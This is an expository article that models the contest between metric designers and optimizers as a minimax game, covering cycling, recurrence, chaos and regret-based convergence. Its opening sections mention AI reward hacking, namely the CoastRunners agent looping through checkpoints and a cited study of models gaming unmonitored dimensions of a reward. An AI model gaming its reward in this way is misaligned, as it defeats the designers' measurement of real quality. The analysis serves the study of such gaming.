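# Cycling and non-convergence in minimax learning as a model of contests between metrics and optimizers

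## A measure and its optimizer as two players in a game

Minimax learning is the study of repeated games in which one player tries to keep a quantity small, the other tries to make it large, and each adjusts its strategy in response to the other's recent play. Mathematicians have worked on such games since the middle of the twentieth century, and interest rose again in the 2010s, when machine-learning researchers began to train pairs of neural networks against each other. The same mathematics can model a more familiar contest, in which one person sets a measure and another learns to score well on it.

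The *designer* in that contest is the player who sets or revises the measure. The measure might be a school exam, a hospital target, or a reward model, which is a program that scores an AI system's output during training. The *optimizer* is the player who adapts its behavior to score well, such as a hospital manager or the AI system. An *exploit* is behavior that scores well but lacks the quality the measure stands for.

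### Goodhart's law and the round of revision

Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) that this wording is Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase of a 1975 remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's remark was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes.

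*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) retells an apocryphal Soviet story about a nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) includes a stock example from AI, in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly through checkpoints that gave rewards instead of finishing the race.

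*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, three of which need only one actor. First, selecting hard on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Second, extreme scores may lie in a region where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds. Third, the designer's own intervention can break the link. For example, pupils in the front row tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils there will probably destroy the correlation. The fourth mechanism, called adversarial, involves an agent with goals of its own. In the paper's simplest model of it, the agent chooses what to pursue after seeing the metric that the regulator has chosen. A game seems the natural model only for this mechanism, because the other three have no opponent who responds to each move.

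In each round of such a contest, the designer sets a measure, the optimizer adapts to it, and the designer finds the exploit and revises the measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe a similar cycle in current AI safety practice, in which engineers discover a hack, patch the reward model and start again, and each fix tends to bring new gaming along some dimension that nobody was monitoring. They also prove that if an agent has limited effort to spend and the evaluation covers fewer qualities than the designer cares about, the agent will put too little effort into the qualities left out. This theorem is about a fixed evaluation, and the "equilibrium" of the title is the agent's best allocation of effort against it. The result gives a reason to expect an exploit in every round, but it doesn't establish how the contest develops over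 many rounds.

### The two-check game

In a small game played over many rounds, the designer has two checks, A and B, and can run only one per round. The optimizer has two exploits, a and b. Check A stops only exploit a, and check B stops only exploit b. When not stopped, exploit a does 3 units of damage and exploit b does 1.

| Damage | Exploit a | Exploit b |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 0 | 1 |
| Check B | 3 | 0 |

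The nail factory roughly fits this pattern. A target based on the number of nails would prevent enormous nails but allow huge numbers of tiny ones, while a target in tonnes does the reverse.

A *payoff* is what a player gets from a given pair of choices. If the designer runs check B and the optimizer uses exploit a, the optimizer's payoff is 3 and the designer's is −3. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single table of damages describes both sides. Real designers and optimizers may be less squarely opposed. A *best response* is the option that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The optimizer's best response to check A is exploit b, and the designer's best response to exploit b is check B.

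An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The two-check game has none if each player must pick one option and stick to it. The optimizer would rather switch exploits in any cell of the table where the damage is 0, and the designer would rather switch checks in any cell where it is 1 or 3. Moving second is therefore a large advantage. A designer who has to commit openly will choose A, which limits the damage to 1, while B could allow 3. An optimizer that has to commit openly does no damage, because each exploit has a check that stops it.

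Randomizing closes the gap between 0 and 1. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's options, such as tossing a coin between A and B. Let the designer run check A with probability p. Exploit a gets through only when B is running, so its expected damage is 3(1 − p). Exploit b gets through only when A is running, so its expected damage is p. The optimizer will use whichever is larger, and the designer therefore wants to make the larger of the two as small as possible. As p rises one of them falls and the other grows, so the best point is where they meet:

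3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

At that point, either exploit does an expected 0.75 damage per round. If the optimizer uses exploit a with probability q, the expected damage is 1 − q when the designer runs check A and 3q when the designer runs check B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the expected damage is again 0.75. So at equilibrium the designer runs check A three times in four, and the optimizer uses exploit a one time in four.

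The optimizer mostly uses its weaker exploit because the designer guards mostly against the stronger one. If exploit a did 9 units of damage instead of 3, the designer would run check A nine times in ten, the optimizer would use a only one time in ten, and the expected damage would rise only to 0.9. In general, if the exploit that A misses does damage u and the exploit that B misses does damage v, the designer runs A with probability v/(u + v) and the expected damage is uv/(u + v).

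*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens its chapter on zero-sum games with a betting game of the same form. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. With 1 and 2 in place of 1 and 3, the formula gives a loss of 2/3 for the hider, which matches the book's answer. This is the game's *minimax value*, the smallest worst-case loss that the minimizing player can secure. John von Neumann proved that in every zero-sum game with finitely many options, this value equals the most that the maximizing player can guarantee, provided both players can use mixed strategies.

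### What the designer has to hide

The figure of 0.75 depends on the optimizer not knowing which check is running when it acts. It may know the probabilities, though. Karlin and Peres stress that a player's guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy. An optimizer that has learned that A runs three times in four can still do no more than 0.75 damage on average, whichever exploit it uses. An optimizer that sees the actual draw will use b whenever A is running and a whenever B is, for an average of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. If the optimizer can see the draw, randomizing is therefore worse than always running A, which limits the damage to 1.

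Designers outside the laboratory have tried such concealment. In the first two years of star ratings for England's National Health Service, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how the ratings would reflect them. Bevan and Hood liken this to an unseen exam, where a student's safest course is to cover the whole syllabus. They also suggest putting unpredictable weights on the targets, so that the manager of the nail factory would not know whether tonnage or the number of nails would count. This is very nearly the designer's mixed strategy in the two-check game. Bevan and Hood would limit the unpredictability, because managers who cannot foresee anything about the assessment may become fatalistic and treat it as a lottery.

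Manheim lists secrecy and randomization as separate defenses against gaming, and warns that secrecy tends to wear off because people work out from the rewards what the designer is measuring. The two-check game suggests that this matters much more for a fixed secret than for a fresh draw. A hidden check that never changes is a single option that the optimizer has yet to discover. Once the optimizer discovers it, the designer loses 1 every round with check A and 3 with check B. A designer who draws the check afresh each round does no worse if the odds leak.

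Manheim also recommends combining several metrics, since the behaviors that satisfy them will often conflict. A designer who could run A and B together would end the two-check game immediately, with no damage in any round. The game therefore models only contests in which the designer can't run both checks together, either because of cost or because the checks are incompatible.

### Patching the last exploit

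Most people who revise a measure fix what went wrong last time rather than solve for an equilibrium. In the two-check game, this means always running the check that stops the most recent exploit. Suppose the designer starts with check A, and the optimizer sees the current check before it acts.

| Round | Check | Exploit | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | b | 1 |
| 2 | B | a | 3 |
| 3 | A | b | 1 |
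| 4 | B | a | 3 |

The optimizer answers A with b. The designer responds with B, which stops b, and the optimizer moves to a. The designer then brings back A. The sequence A, b, B, a repeats as long as both players keep responding this way, and the average damage is 2 per round. If the designer always used check A, the average would be 1. The hidden equilibrium mix would lower it to 0.75.

So the designer who works hardest gets the worst results, even though every revision looks sensible. Each new check stops the exploit that prompted it, but the designer is choosing a best response to a move that the optimizer is about to abandon.

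How much worse patching does than keeping the better check depends on u and v. The patching designer suffers damage of u and v in alternate rounds, an average of (u + v)/2, while a designer who keeps the better check suffers the smaller of the two every round. If both exploits did the same damage, the two approaches would do equally well. Patching does less badly if the optimizer cannot see the current check and instead responds to the one from the previous round, just as the designer responds to the previous round's exploit. Starting from check A and exploit a, play then cycles through all four cells of the table, with damages of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The average damage falls to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 under the hidden mix.

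### Following play over many rounds

Three more terms are needed to say precisely whether play is settling down. An *iterate* is the pair of strategies in use at one step of a repeated process. The *last iterate* is the pair from the most recent round. In the patching table after round 4, it is check B with exploit a. The *average iterate* is the average of the strategies each player has used so far. After those four rounds, it is half A and half B for the designer, and half a and half b for the optimizer.

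*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard measure of distance from equilibrium, the *duality gap*. This is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Under patching, the gap of the last iterate keeps alternating between 1 and 3. The average iterate does not reach equilibrium either. In it, the designer runs each check half the time and the optimizer uses each exploit half the time. The optimizer could do 1.5 damage by switching to exploit a, and the designer could hold the damage to 0.5 by switching to check A, so the gap is 1.

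Patching jumps from one option to the other. Many learning rules, including those that train neural networks, move by small steps instead, and for these the key quantity is the *gradient*, the list of slopes that tells how fast the payoff changes as each adjustable number changes. If p is again the probability of check A and q the probability of exploit a, the expected damage in the two-check game is

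D(p, q) = p + 3q − 4pq.

The slope in p is 1 − 4q and the slope in q is 3 − 4p. When both players mix evenly, the slopes are −1 and +1, so the designer can lower the damage by running A a little more often, and the optimizer can raise it by using a a little more often. Both slopes are zero at the equilibrium, p = 3/4 and q = 1/4. Players at the equilibrium have no reason to move, but they will not necessarily reach it if they start somewhere else and each follow their own slope.

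Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) summarize what is known about convergence in zero-sum games in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*. If both players use no-regret rules, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed option in hindsight, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Their latest strategies need not, and under several well-known no-regret rules they diverge or enter a limit cycle. A designer who has to work with the current measure will care about the latest strategies at least as much as about the average.

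The two-check game has only two exploits, so an optimizer that keeps changing must return to an old one. In a larger game it may not have to. In the whack-a-mole that Wang and Huang describe, each patch is followed by an exploit along a dimension that nobody had monitored before. An observer who saw only the scores rise and collapse after every revision could easily mistake one pattern for the other. If old exploits return, the designer can keep the old checks and mix them, but no old check would help against an exploit that is new each time. When a designer repeatedly revises a measure and an optimizer adapts each time, does the process converge, cycle, or diverge?

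## Theory: why simple learning rules circle or spiral outward

The outcome depends on details that look minor, such as whether the two players move together or take turns. A game with one number per player is enough to show why. The designer picks a number x, the optimizer picks a number y, and the payoff is

f(x, y) = xy.

The designer tries to minimize the payoff and the optimizer tries to maximize it. x and y can be any real numbers. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, because if either player picks 0, the payoff is 0 whatever the other does.

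This is the two-check game in other coordinates. Let x = 3/4 − p and y = q − 1/4, which measure how far each probability is from its equilibrium value. The expected damage p + 3q − 4pq then becomes 0.75 + 4xy. The only important difference is that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

### Circles in continuous time

*Gradient descent-ascent*, or GDA, is the rule under which the designer moves down the slope of the payoff while the optimizer moves up it. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players adjust continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y changes at the rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate

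2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0.

So play circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance, once every 2π units of time, even though each player always moves in the right direction given where the other is now. Suppose x is 1 and y is 0. The optimizer raises y because x is positive. The designer lowers x as long as y is positive, so x falls past 0. Once x is negative, the optimizer lowers y, and so on around the circle.

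### Simultaneous and alternating steps

People revise measures in steps rather than continuously. In a *simultaneous* step of size h, both players look at the current position and move together, so that x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx. The new squared distance is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

since the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, a distance of 1 grows to about 1.64 after 100 steps and to about 145 after 1,000.

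*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the spiral with a picture. The continuous motion follows a circle, but a simultaneous step follows the tangent at the current point, so it always ends outside the circle.

Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. At h = 0.1 each full turn widens the orbit by about 37 percent, and at h = 0.01 by about 3 percent. Steps that shrink over time may not stop it either. If the step in round t is 1/√t, a common choice in learning algorithms, the squared distance after n rounds is n + 1 times its starting value, so the distance has grown tenfold after 99 rounds. Steps of 1/t shrink fast enough to keep the distance below 1.92 times its starting value, but the players circle the equilibrium ever more slowly and never approach it.

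In an *alternating* step the players take turns. The designer moves first, from x to x − hy, and the optimizer responds to the designer's new position instead of the old one. Multiplying out shows that this leaves one quantity unchanged:

x² − hxy + y².

If the optimizer moves first, the sign of the middle term flips. For any h below 2, the points that share one value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and play stays on that ellipse, so the players neither spiral outward nor converge. With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0, the distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

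Bailey and colleagues prove this for games in which each player controls many numbers and the payoff is a matrix version of xy. The two players may use different step sizes, and the steps need not shrink. The geometric mean of the two step sizes must be at most 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can stretch a vector. They allow equality, but the inequality has to be strict. In the xy game, equality means h = 2, and play that starts at (1, 0) then goes to (1, 2), (−3, −4) and (5, 6), and keeps growing.

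They also prove that the alternating process is *recurrent*, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Each half of an alternating step slides the plane sideways without changing any area, like pushing a deck of cards askew, so a set of starting points keeps its area as play moves it around. They illustrate this with a cat-shaped set of points that grows under simultaneous steps but only changes shape under alternating ones.

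Turn-taking is probably the better model of how most measures are revised, since the designer usually publishes a new measure and the optimizer then adapts to it. Machine-learning practice also favors it. Bailey and colleagues point out that training two neural networks in turn saves memory, because the program need not store the previous version of either network. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) describes alternation as a trick that programmers of large games such as poker adopted because it worked much better, well before theory could explain why.

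Most of that theory concerns players who can choose any number. Nan and colleagues extend part of it to probabilities, but their guarantee is about average play. In the two-check game, the theory for unlimited numbers still applies to small orbits, because an ellipse inside the square of allowed probabilities never touches an edge.

### Rotation and contraction

Each of these steps multiplies the position (x, y) by a fixed matrix. The matrix's *eigenvalues* are numbers that summarize the effect of repeated multiplication. When they are a pair of complex numbers, as here, their angle determines how far the position turns at each step. Their size determines whether the orbit grows (above 1), shrinks (below 1) or does neither (exactly 1).

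For simultaneous steps in the xy game, the eigenvalues are 1 ± ih, where i is the square root of −1, and their size is √(1 + h²), which is above 1 for every h. For alternating steps with h below 2, the size is exactly 1. Neither rule pulls the players inward. All the motion comes from the term xy, which makes each player's slope depend on the other player's position and produces only rotation.

A pull inward appears if each player also pays for going to extremes. Let the payoff be

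f(x, y) = xy + (m/2)(x² − y²),

with m above 0. The designer now has a reason of its own to bring x back toward 0, and the optimizer has one to bring back y. Under simultaneous steps the eigenvalues become 1 − hm ± ih. Their squared size is (1 − hm)² + h², which is below 1 exactly when

h < 2m/(1 + m²).

For m = 0.1, the limit is about 0.198. This table shows the distance from equilibrium for a run that starts at x = 1, y = 0 and uses a step size of 0.1.

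| Rule | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, payoff xy | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating, payoff xy | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Simultaneous, with m = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

With steps of 0.3, play in the same game with m = 0.1 spirals outward again, and the distance reaches about 4.6 after 100 simultaneous steps. If the players take turns instead, the eigenvalues have size 1 − hm, or 0.97, and play converges. Two contests with the same payoffs and step size can therefore end in opposite ways, depending on whether one player sees the other's latest move before making its own.

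The two-check game has no such inward pull. Its expected damage is linear in p for fixed q, and in q for fixed p. The same is true of every game with a finite table of payoffs, because a player's expected payoff is an average weighted by that player's own probabilities. Without an added penalty or a better update rule (the best known are extragradient and optimistic methods), the players in the two-check game can only circle or spiral.

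### Learning over a list of options

Real designers often choose from a list of checks rather than a point on a number line. The standard family of rules for this case is *follow-the-regularized-leader*. The player keeps a running score for each option, equal to the total payoff it would have earned so far. Always choosing the option with the highest score would make the player switch abruptly, much as the patching designer does. The rule avoids this by choosing the mixed strategy that maximizes expected score minus a penalty, the *regularizer*, which is larger for more concentrated strategies.

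The best-known member of the family is *multiplicative weights*. Each round, the player multiplies the probability of every option by the exponential of h times that option's payoff, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose both players in the two-check game start by mixing evenly and h is 0.1. Against the optimizer's mix, the designer would lose 0.5 by running check A and 1.5 by running check B, so the designer's probability of running A rises from 50 to about 52.5 percent.

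In continuous time this rule becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. An option's share grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's current average. For the two-check game the equations are

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(4q − 1),

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)(3 − 4p).

The designer runs check A more often whenever exploit a is more common than one time in four, and the optimizer uses exploit a more often whenever check A runs less than three times in four. Both rates are zero at the equilibrium. Everywhere else inside the square of probabilities, play moves while keeping this sum constant:

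(3/4) ln p + (1/4) ln(1 − p) + (1/4) ln q + (3/4) ln(1 − q).

The designer's half changes at the rate (4q − 1)(3 − 4p)/4 and the optimizer's half at the opposite rate, so their sum stays constant, like x² + y² in the xy game. The sum is largest at the equilibrium, where it is about −1.125, and each lower value corresponds to a closed curve around that point.

If both players start by mixing evenly, the sum is about −1.386 and stays there. The designer's use of check A then swings between about 39 and 96 percent, and the optimizer's use of exploit a between about 4 and 61 percent. Once per cycle, when the designer's use of check A is at its lowest, an optimizer that switched entirely to exploit a would do 1.82 damage per round, compared with 0.75 under the equilibrium mix.

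### The recurrence theorem

In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that this circling occurs in any two-player zero-sum game with an *interior* equilibrium, meaning one where both players use every option with positive probability. If both players use follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time, play is recurrent from almost every starting point, even if their regularizers differ.

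The proof has three parts. First, the rate at which an option's score changes depends only on what the other player is doing. The motion therefore preserves volume in the space of scores, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but can't shrink to a point. Second, a conserved quantity (the sum above is one case) keeps the differences between a player's scores bounded. Third, Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that volume-preserving motion in a bounded region must be recurrent. Intuitively, a cloud that never shrinks will run out of new space and overlap places it has already been.

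The result is stronger in the two-check game, where play follows a single closed curve and so repeats exactly. With more options, the players move in a space of more dimensions. They still return close to where they started, but the theorem gives no limit on how long that takes.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in games without an interior equilibrium, players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. Suppose the optimizer had a third exploit that did 0.5 units of damage whichever check was running. The other two exploits each do 0.75 against the equilibrium mix of checks, so the optimizer would gradually abandon the third and the old cycle would continue. Play converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is *pure*, meaning each player sticks to one option. If check B let exploit b do 2 units of damage rather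 than none, check A would be better against both exploits, and the players would settle on check A and exploit b.

The theorem still holds if the designer's loss is always twice the optimizer's gain, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not destroy recurrence. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) extend the theorem to payoffs that change over time, provided that the changes repeat on a fixed schedule and the equilibrium stays the same. In the two-check game, this would cover damages that rise and fall in proportion with the season, since the equilibrium depends only on their ratio. They also show that recurrence can fail unless both conditions hold. A contest in which somebody keeps inventing new exploits would meet neither condition.

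### Drift to the boundary

Play circles in continuous time but spirals outward in discrete rounds, for the same reason as in the xy game. The natural coordinates are the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)) for the designer and the matching expression for the optimizer. In these coordinates, the conserved sum is constant along closed curves that bulge outward everywhere. A simultaneous round of multiplicative weights moves along a tangent to the current curve, so it lands outside the curve. One round with h = 0.1, starting from even mixes, lowers the sum from −1.3863 to −1.3888, and every later round lowers it further.

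*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that play under multiplicative weights moves away from an interior equilibrium and toward the boundary, where some option has almost no chance of use. The result also covers different and even decreasing step sizes, other regularizers, and networks of more than two players. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) independently reached the same conclusion for constant steps of at most 1/4, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For any probability threshold above zero, at least one option is below it in every round from some point on.

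But the abandoned options come back. Cheung proves that if the equilibrium is unique and interior and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall below any given level infinitely often and also rise above a fixed level infinitely often. The fixed level depends on how much the value of the game changes when a player loses an option. For the two-check game, the steps have to be below about 0.012 after the scaling, and the fixed level is only about 1.2 percent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that abandoned options ever become common again.

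The drift harms the designer because the log-odds can move only a limited amount in one round. With h = 0.1 in the original units of damage, the log-odds of check A can rise by at most 0.3 per round. If the designer has let check A fall to one chance in 10,000, getting back to an even mix takes at least 31 rounds. The optimizer uses exploit a for nearly all of that time, and the damage is close to 3 per round for most of it. A designer who follows the evidence faithfully can thus go through long stretches of almost pure play, which visit the four cells of the table in the same order as the patching players who could see only the previous round.

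Gradient steps on the probabilities have a similar result. Because of the factor 4 in 0.75 + 4xy, steps of 0.025 in the two-check game correspond to h = 0.1 in the xy game. Play that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium is 0.25 from it after about 185 rounds, and at that distance it can hit the edge where the designer always runs check A or the optimizer never uses exploit a. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proves that in games with two options per player, unless play starts at the equilibrium, there is some round after which at least one player uses a single option with certainty in every round.

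These results all concern simultaneous updates. If the players of the two-check game take turns under multiplicative weights, each half-round preserves area in the log-odds, as in the xy game, so the area no longer grows steadily. This does not prove that play stays in a bounded region, and the proof by Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras covers only unconstrained gradient steps.

### Chaos

Circling is easy to predict, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that learning in a slightly larger game can be hard to predict even in continuous time. They simulated two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator equation. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In a tie, the first player gains a small amount ε and the second loses the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

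With ε = 0, every orbit was regular. Of the five reported starting points, three gave chaotic orbits at ε = 0.25 and four did at ε = 0.5. These starting points differed only slightly. The first player always began by playing rock half the time and paper between 1 and 5 percent of the time. Chaos here means that a tiny difference between two starts grows exponentially on average. In the most chaotic case at ε = 0.25, the difference doubled about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic orbits lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given start will produce.

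This is consistent with the recurrence theorem. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* covers this game too, and *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) likewise notes that the orbits in Sato and colleagues' system are chaotic but keep a constant distance from equilibrium (by a measure suited to probabilities) and return almost exactly to where they began. The players' average payoffs also equal those at equilibrium, although payoffs in individual rounds vary more. This kind of chaos needs at least four dimensions in continuous time. Rock-paper-scissors has four, two for each player, but the two-check game has too few.

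Sato and colleagues argue that if one player's learning follows a regular orbit, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can predict the next moves and profit from them. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because nobody can exploit either one. They offer no proof, but the point about regular orbits applies directly to a designer who rotates through the same checks on a regular schedule.

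Their model also assumes perfect memory, in which the first round counts as much as the latest. Sato and Crutchfield show in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* that when older experience fades, the conserved quantity generally disappears, and play can show limit cycles, irregular bursts or a different kind of chaos. Galla and Farmer (2011) similarly report in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* that learning in two-player games with randomly generated payoffs could reach a fixed point, a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor. Designers tend to remember recent scandals better than old ones, so the orbits described by the recurrence theorem may be rarer in practice than the theorem suggests.

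For discrete steps, Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove a form of chaos in every zero-sum game except trivial ones where each player has an option that is always best. They follow a set of starting points in the space of cumulative payoffs as both players simultaneously update with multiplicative weights. The volume of this set grows exponentially as long as no option's probability falls below a fixed level. The distance between two nearby starting points can then double within a number of rounds proportional to 1/h², where h is the step size. The proof needs very small steps, at most 1/512 for two options per player with payoffs between −1 and 1, although there is also a version with slowly decreasing steps.

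The same calculation gives another way to show that play approaches the boundary. Each cumulative payoff can change by at most a fixed amount per round, so the volume of the cloud can grow no faster than a power of the number of rounds. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, so some of the starting points must reach a state in which an option has almost died out.

This is a weaker kind of unpredictability than the one in rock-paper-scissors. Under simultaneous steps, even the spiral in the xy game meets the definition, because two nearby starting points move apart exponentially, at the same rate as they move away from the equilibrium. Yet a simple formula predicts both paths. In the two-check game, multiplicative weights always moves the players around the equilibrium in the same direction, so we can predict which switch comes next, even though a small error about the starting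 point can ruin a forecast of when it will come.

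## Convergence of average play, and what has to be averaged

Play can circle the equilibrium without leaving the designer worse off on average. When both players of the two-check game start from even mixes and learn by multiplicative weights in continuous time, the expected damage swings between about 0.58 and 1. Over each full cycle, however, the designer's probability of using check A averages exactly 75 percent, the optimizer's probability of using exploit a averages 25 percent, and the damage averages 0.75. A theorem about regret explains why these averages match the equilibrium values even though play never gets any closer to the equilibrium.

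### Regret

A player's *regret* is its total loss so far minus the loss it would have suffered by using the best single strategy in every round. In the two-check game, let pₜ be the probability of check A in round t, qₜ the probability of exploit a, and D(p, q) the expected damage. After T rounds, with Σ for the sum over those rounds,

designer's regret = Σ D(pₜ, qₜ) − min Σ D(p, qₜ),

optimizer's regret = max Σ D(pₜ, q) − Σ D(pₜ, qₜ).

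The minimum is over all fixed values of p and the maximum over all fixed values of q. A rule is *no-regret* if its regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

Patching leaves the designer with a lot of regret. Over the four rounds of patching shown earlier, the designer suffers 8 units of damage. Always running check A against the same exploits would have let through only 2 units, so the designer's regret is 6. The optimizer's regret is −2 because it sees each check before it acts, which lets it do better than any fixed exploit.

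The comparison can mislead because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose a designer always runs check A and an optimizer always answers with b. The designer's regret is 1 per round, since check B would have stopped every b. But if the designer had switched to B, the optimizer would soon have switched to exploit a, so the designer could not have kept that gain.

### Why the averages converge

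Suppose we add the two regrets. The damage that the players actually did cancels, which leaves

max Σ D(pₜ, q) − min Σ D(p, qₜ).

Expected damage is linear in each player's probabilities. The sum of D(pₜ, q) over all rounds is therefore T times D(p̄, q), where p̄ is the designer's average strategy, and the same holds for the optimizer's average q̄. The summed regret is then

T × [max D(p̄, q) − min D(p, q̄)],

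and the bracket is the duality gap of the average iterate. So the gap of average play equals the two players' summed regret divided by the number of rounds. For the four rounds of patching this gives (6 − 2)/4 = 1, the same gap as before. If both players use no-regret rules, the gap of their averages must go to zero.

Freund and Schapire used averaging of this kind in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, and they returned to the subject in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a more general version for payoffs that are convex in the designer's choice (the payoff at the average of two choices is never more than the average of their payoffs) and concave in the optimizer's. The gap is then at most the summed regret divided by T, with equality when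 the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, as it is for any finite table of damages.

The designer also gets a guarantee that does not depend on how the optimizer learns. No mix of exploits can force more than the value of the game, 0.75, so some fixed check would have held the average damage to 0.75 per round or less. The designer's average damage is therefore at most 0.75 plus its own regret per round. Freund and Schapire prove this against any opponent, including one that knows the designer's current probabilities. The designer does better against a weak opponent. For example, if the optimizer uses exploit a in every round, the average damage goes to zero.

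The guarantee holds whether or not play ever settles. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic play can all have equally low regret, so a designer who sees the average damage fall to 0.75 cannot tell from that whether the contest is settling.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

For multiplicative weights with d options and losses between −L and L, Orabona derives a regret of at most L√(2T ln d). Losses in the two-check game run from 0 to 3. Subtracting 1.5 from all of them changes neither the play nor the regret, so L is 1.5, and with two options the bound is

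3√(T ln 2 / 2).

Dividing by T gives the following limits.

| Rounds | Regret of each player, at most | Gap of average play, at most | Designer's average damage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 55.8 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 0.035 | 0.77 |

After 10,000 rounds the averages are nearly at equilibrium. After 10 rounds the bound on the gap is larger than the value of the game, so it is no use to someone designing a metric that is revised ten times. Always running check A limits the damage to 1 without any learning, and the learning rule needs 50 rounds to match that guarantee. Most exams, hospital targets and benchmarks are revised fewer than 50 times, but training a neural network can easily involve thousands of updates.

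Actual play can be much better than the bound. If both players start from even mixes and use the step size from the ten-round bound, the average damage over ten rounds is about 0.72 and the gap of the averages is 0.35. By then the designer's average mix is close to equilibrium, with check A at 77 percent, but the optimizer's is still far off, with exploit a at 58 percent instead of 25.

That step size depends on the number of rounds. It is about 0.25 for 10 rounds and 0.008 for 10,000, so the designer has to know roughly how long the contest will last or reduce the steps during play. With steps fixed at 0.1, the bound on the gap never falls below 0.225.

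Only one player has to learn cautiously if the other sees the current mixed strategy and best-responds to it, a case Orabona also treats. The best-responding player's regret is never positive, so the learner's regret alone limits the gap, and every figure in the third column of the table is halved. This case fits a designer who publishes the odds of each check and an optimizer that adapts fully before the next revision. Patching is different because the designer runs a single check with certainty and ignores every round before the last one.

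### Averages that miss the equilibrium

Average play does not approach equilibrium under every learning rule. If each player gives a best response to the other's previous move, play cycles through all four cells of the damage table, so both players' averages are half and half instead of the equilibrium mix. Each player's regret is half a unit per round, so the gap of the averages is 1 after any number of full cycles.

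The average play of gradient descent-ascent can also fail to converge if nothing bounds the players' choices. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, play in the xy game spirals outward from distance 1. After 1,000 steps the average position is about 1.4 from the equilibrium, farther than the starting point, and the distance keeps growing. If the players take turns, the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium after the same number of steps. The theorem about regret doesn't guarantee convergence in the outward spiral, because a player who may choose any number can always find a fixed choice that would have done far better in hindsight.

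Orabona gives an example in which the convergence of the averages depends on bounds. The payoff is (x − 5)(y − 5), x and y must stay between −10 and 10, and the step size in round t is 1/√t. The averages converge to the equilibrium at (5, 5), although the iterates never do.

### Fictitious play

A designer might choose the check that would have done best against all past exploits together, rather than patch only the latest one. If the optimizer treats past checks the same way, the two are using *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player plays the best response to the other's average strategy so far. In the two-check game, the designer runs check A as long as exploit a makes up at least a quarter of past exploits, and the optimizer uses exploit a as long as check A makes up at most three quarters of past checks.

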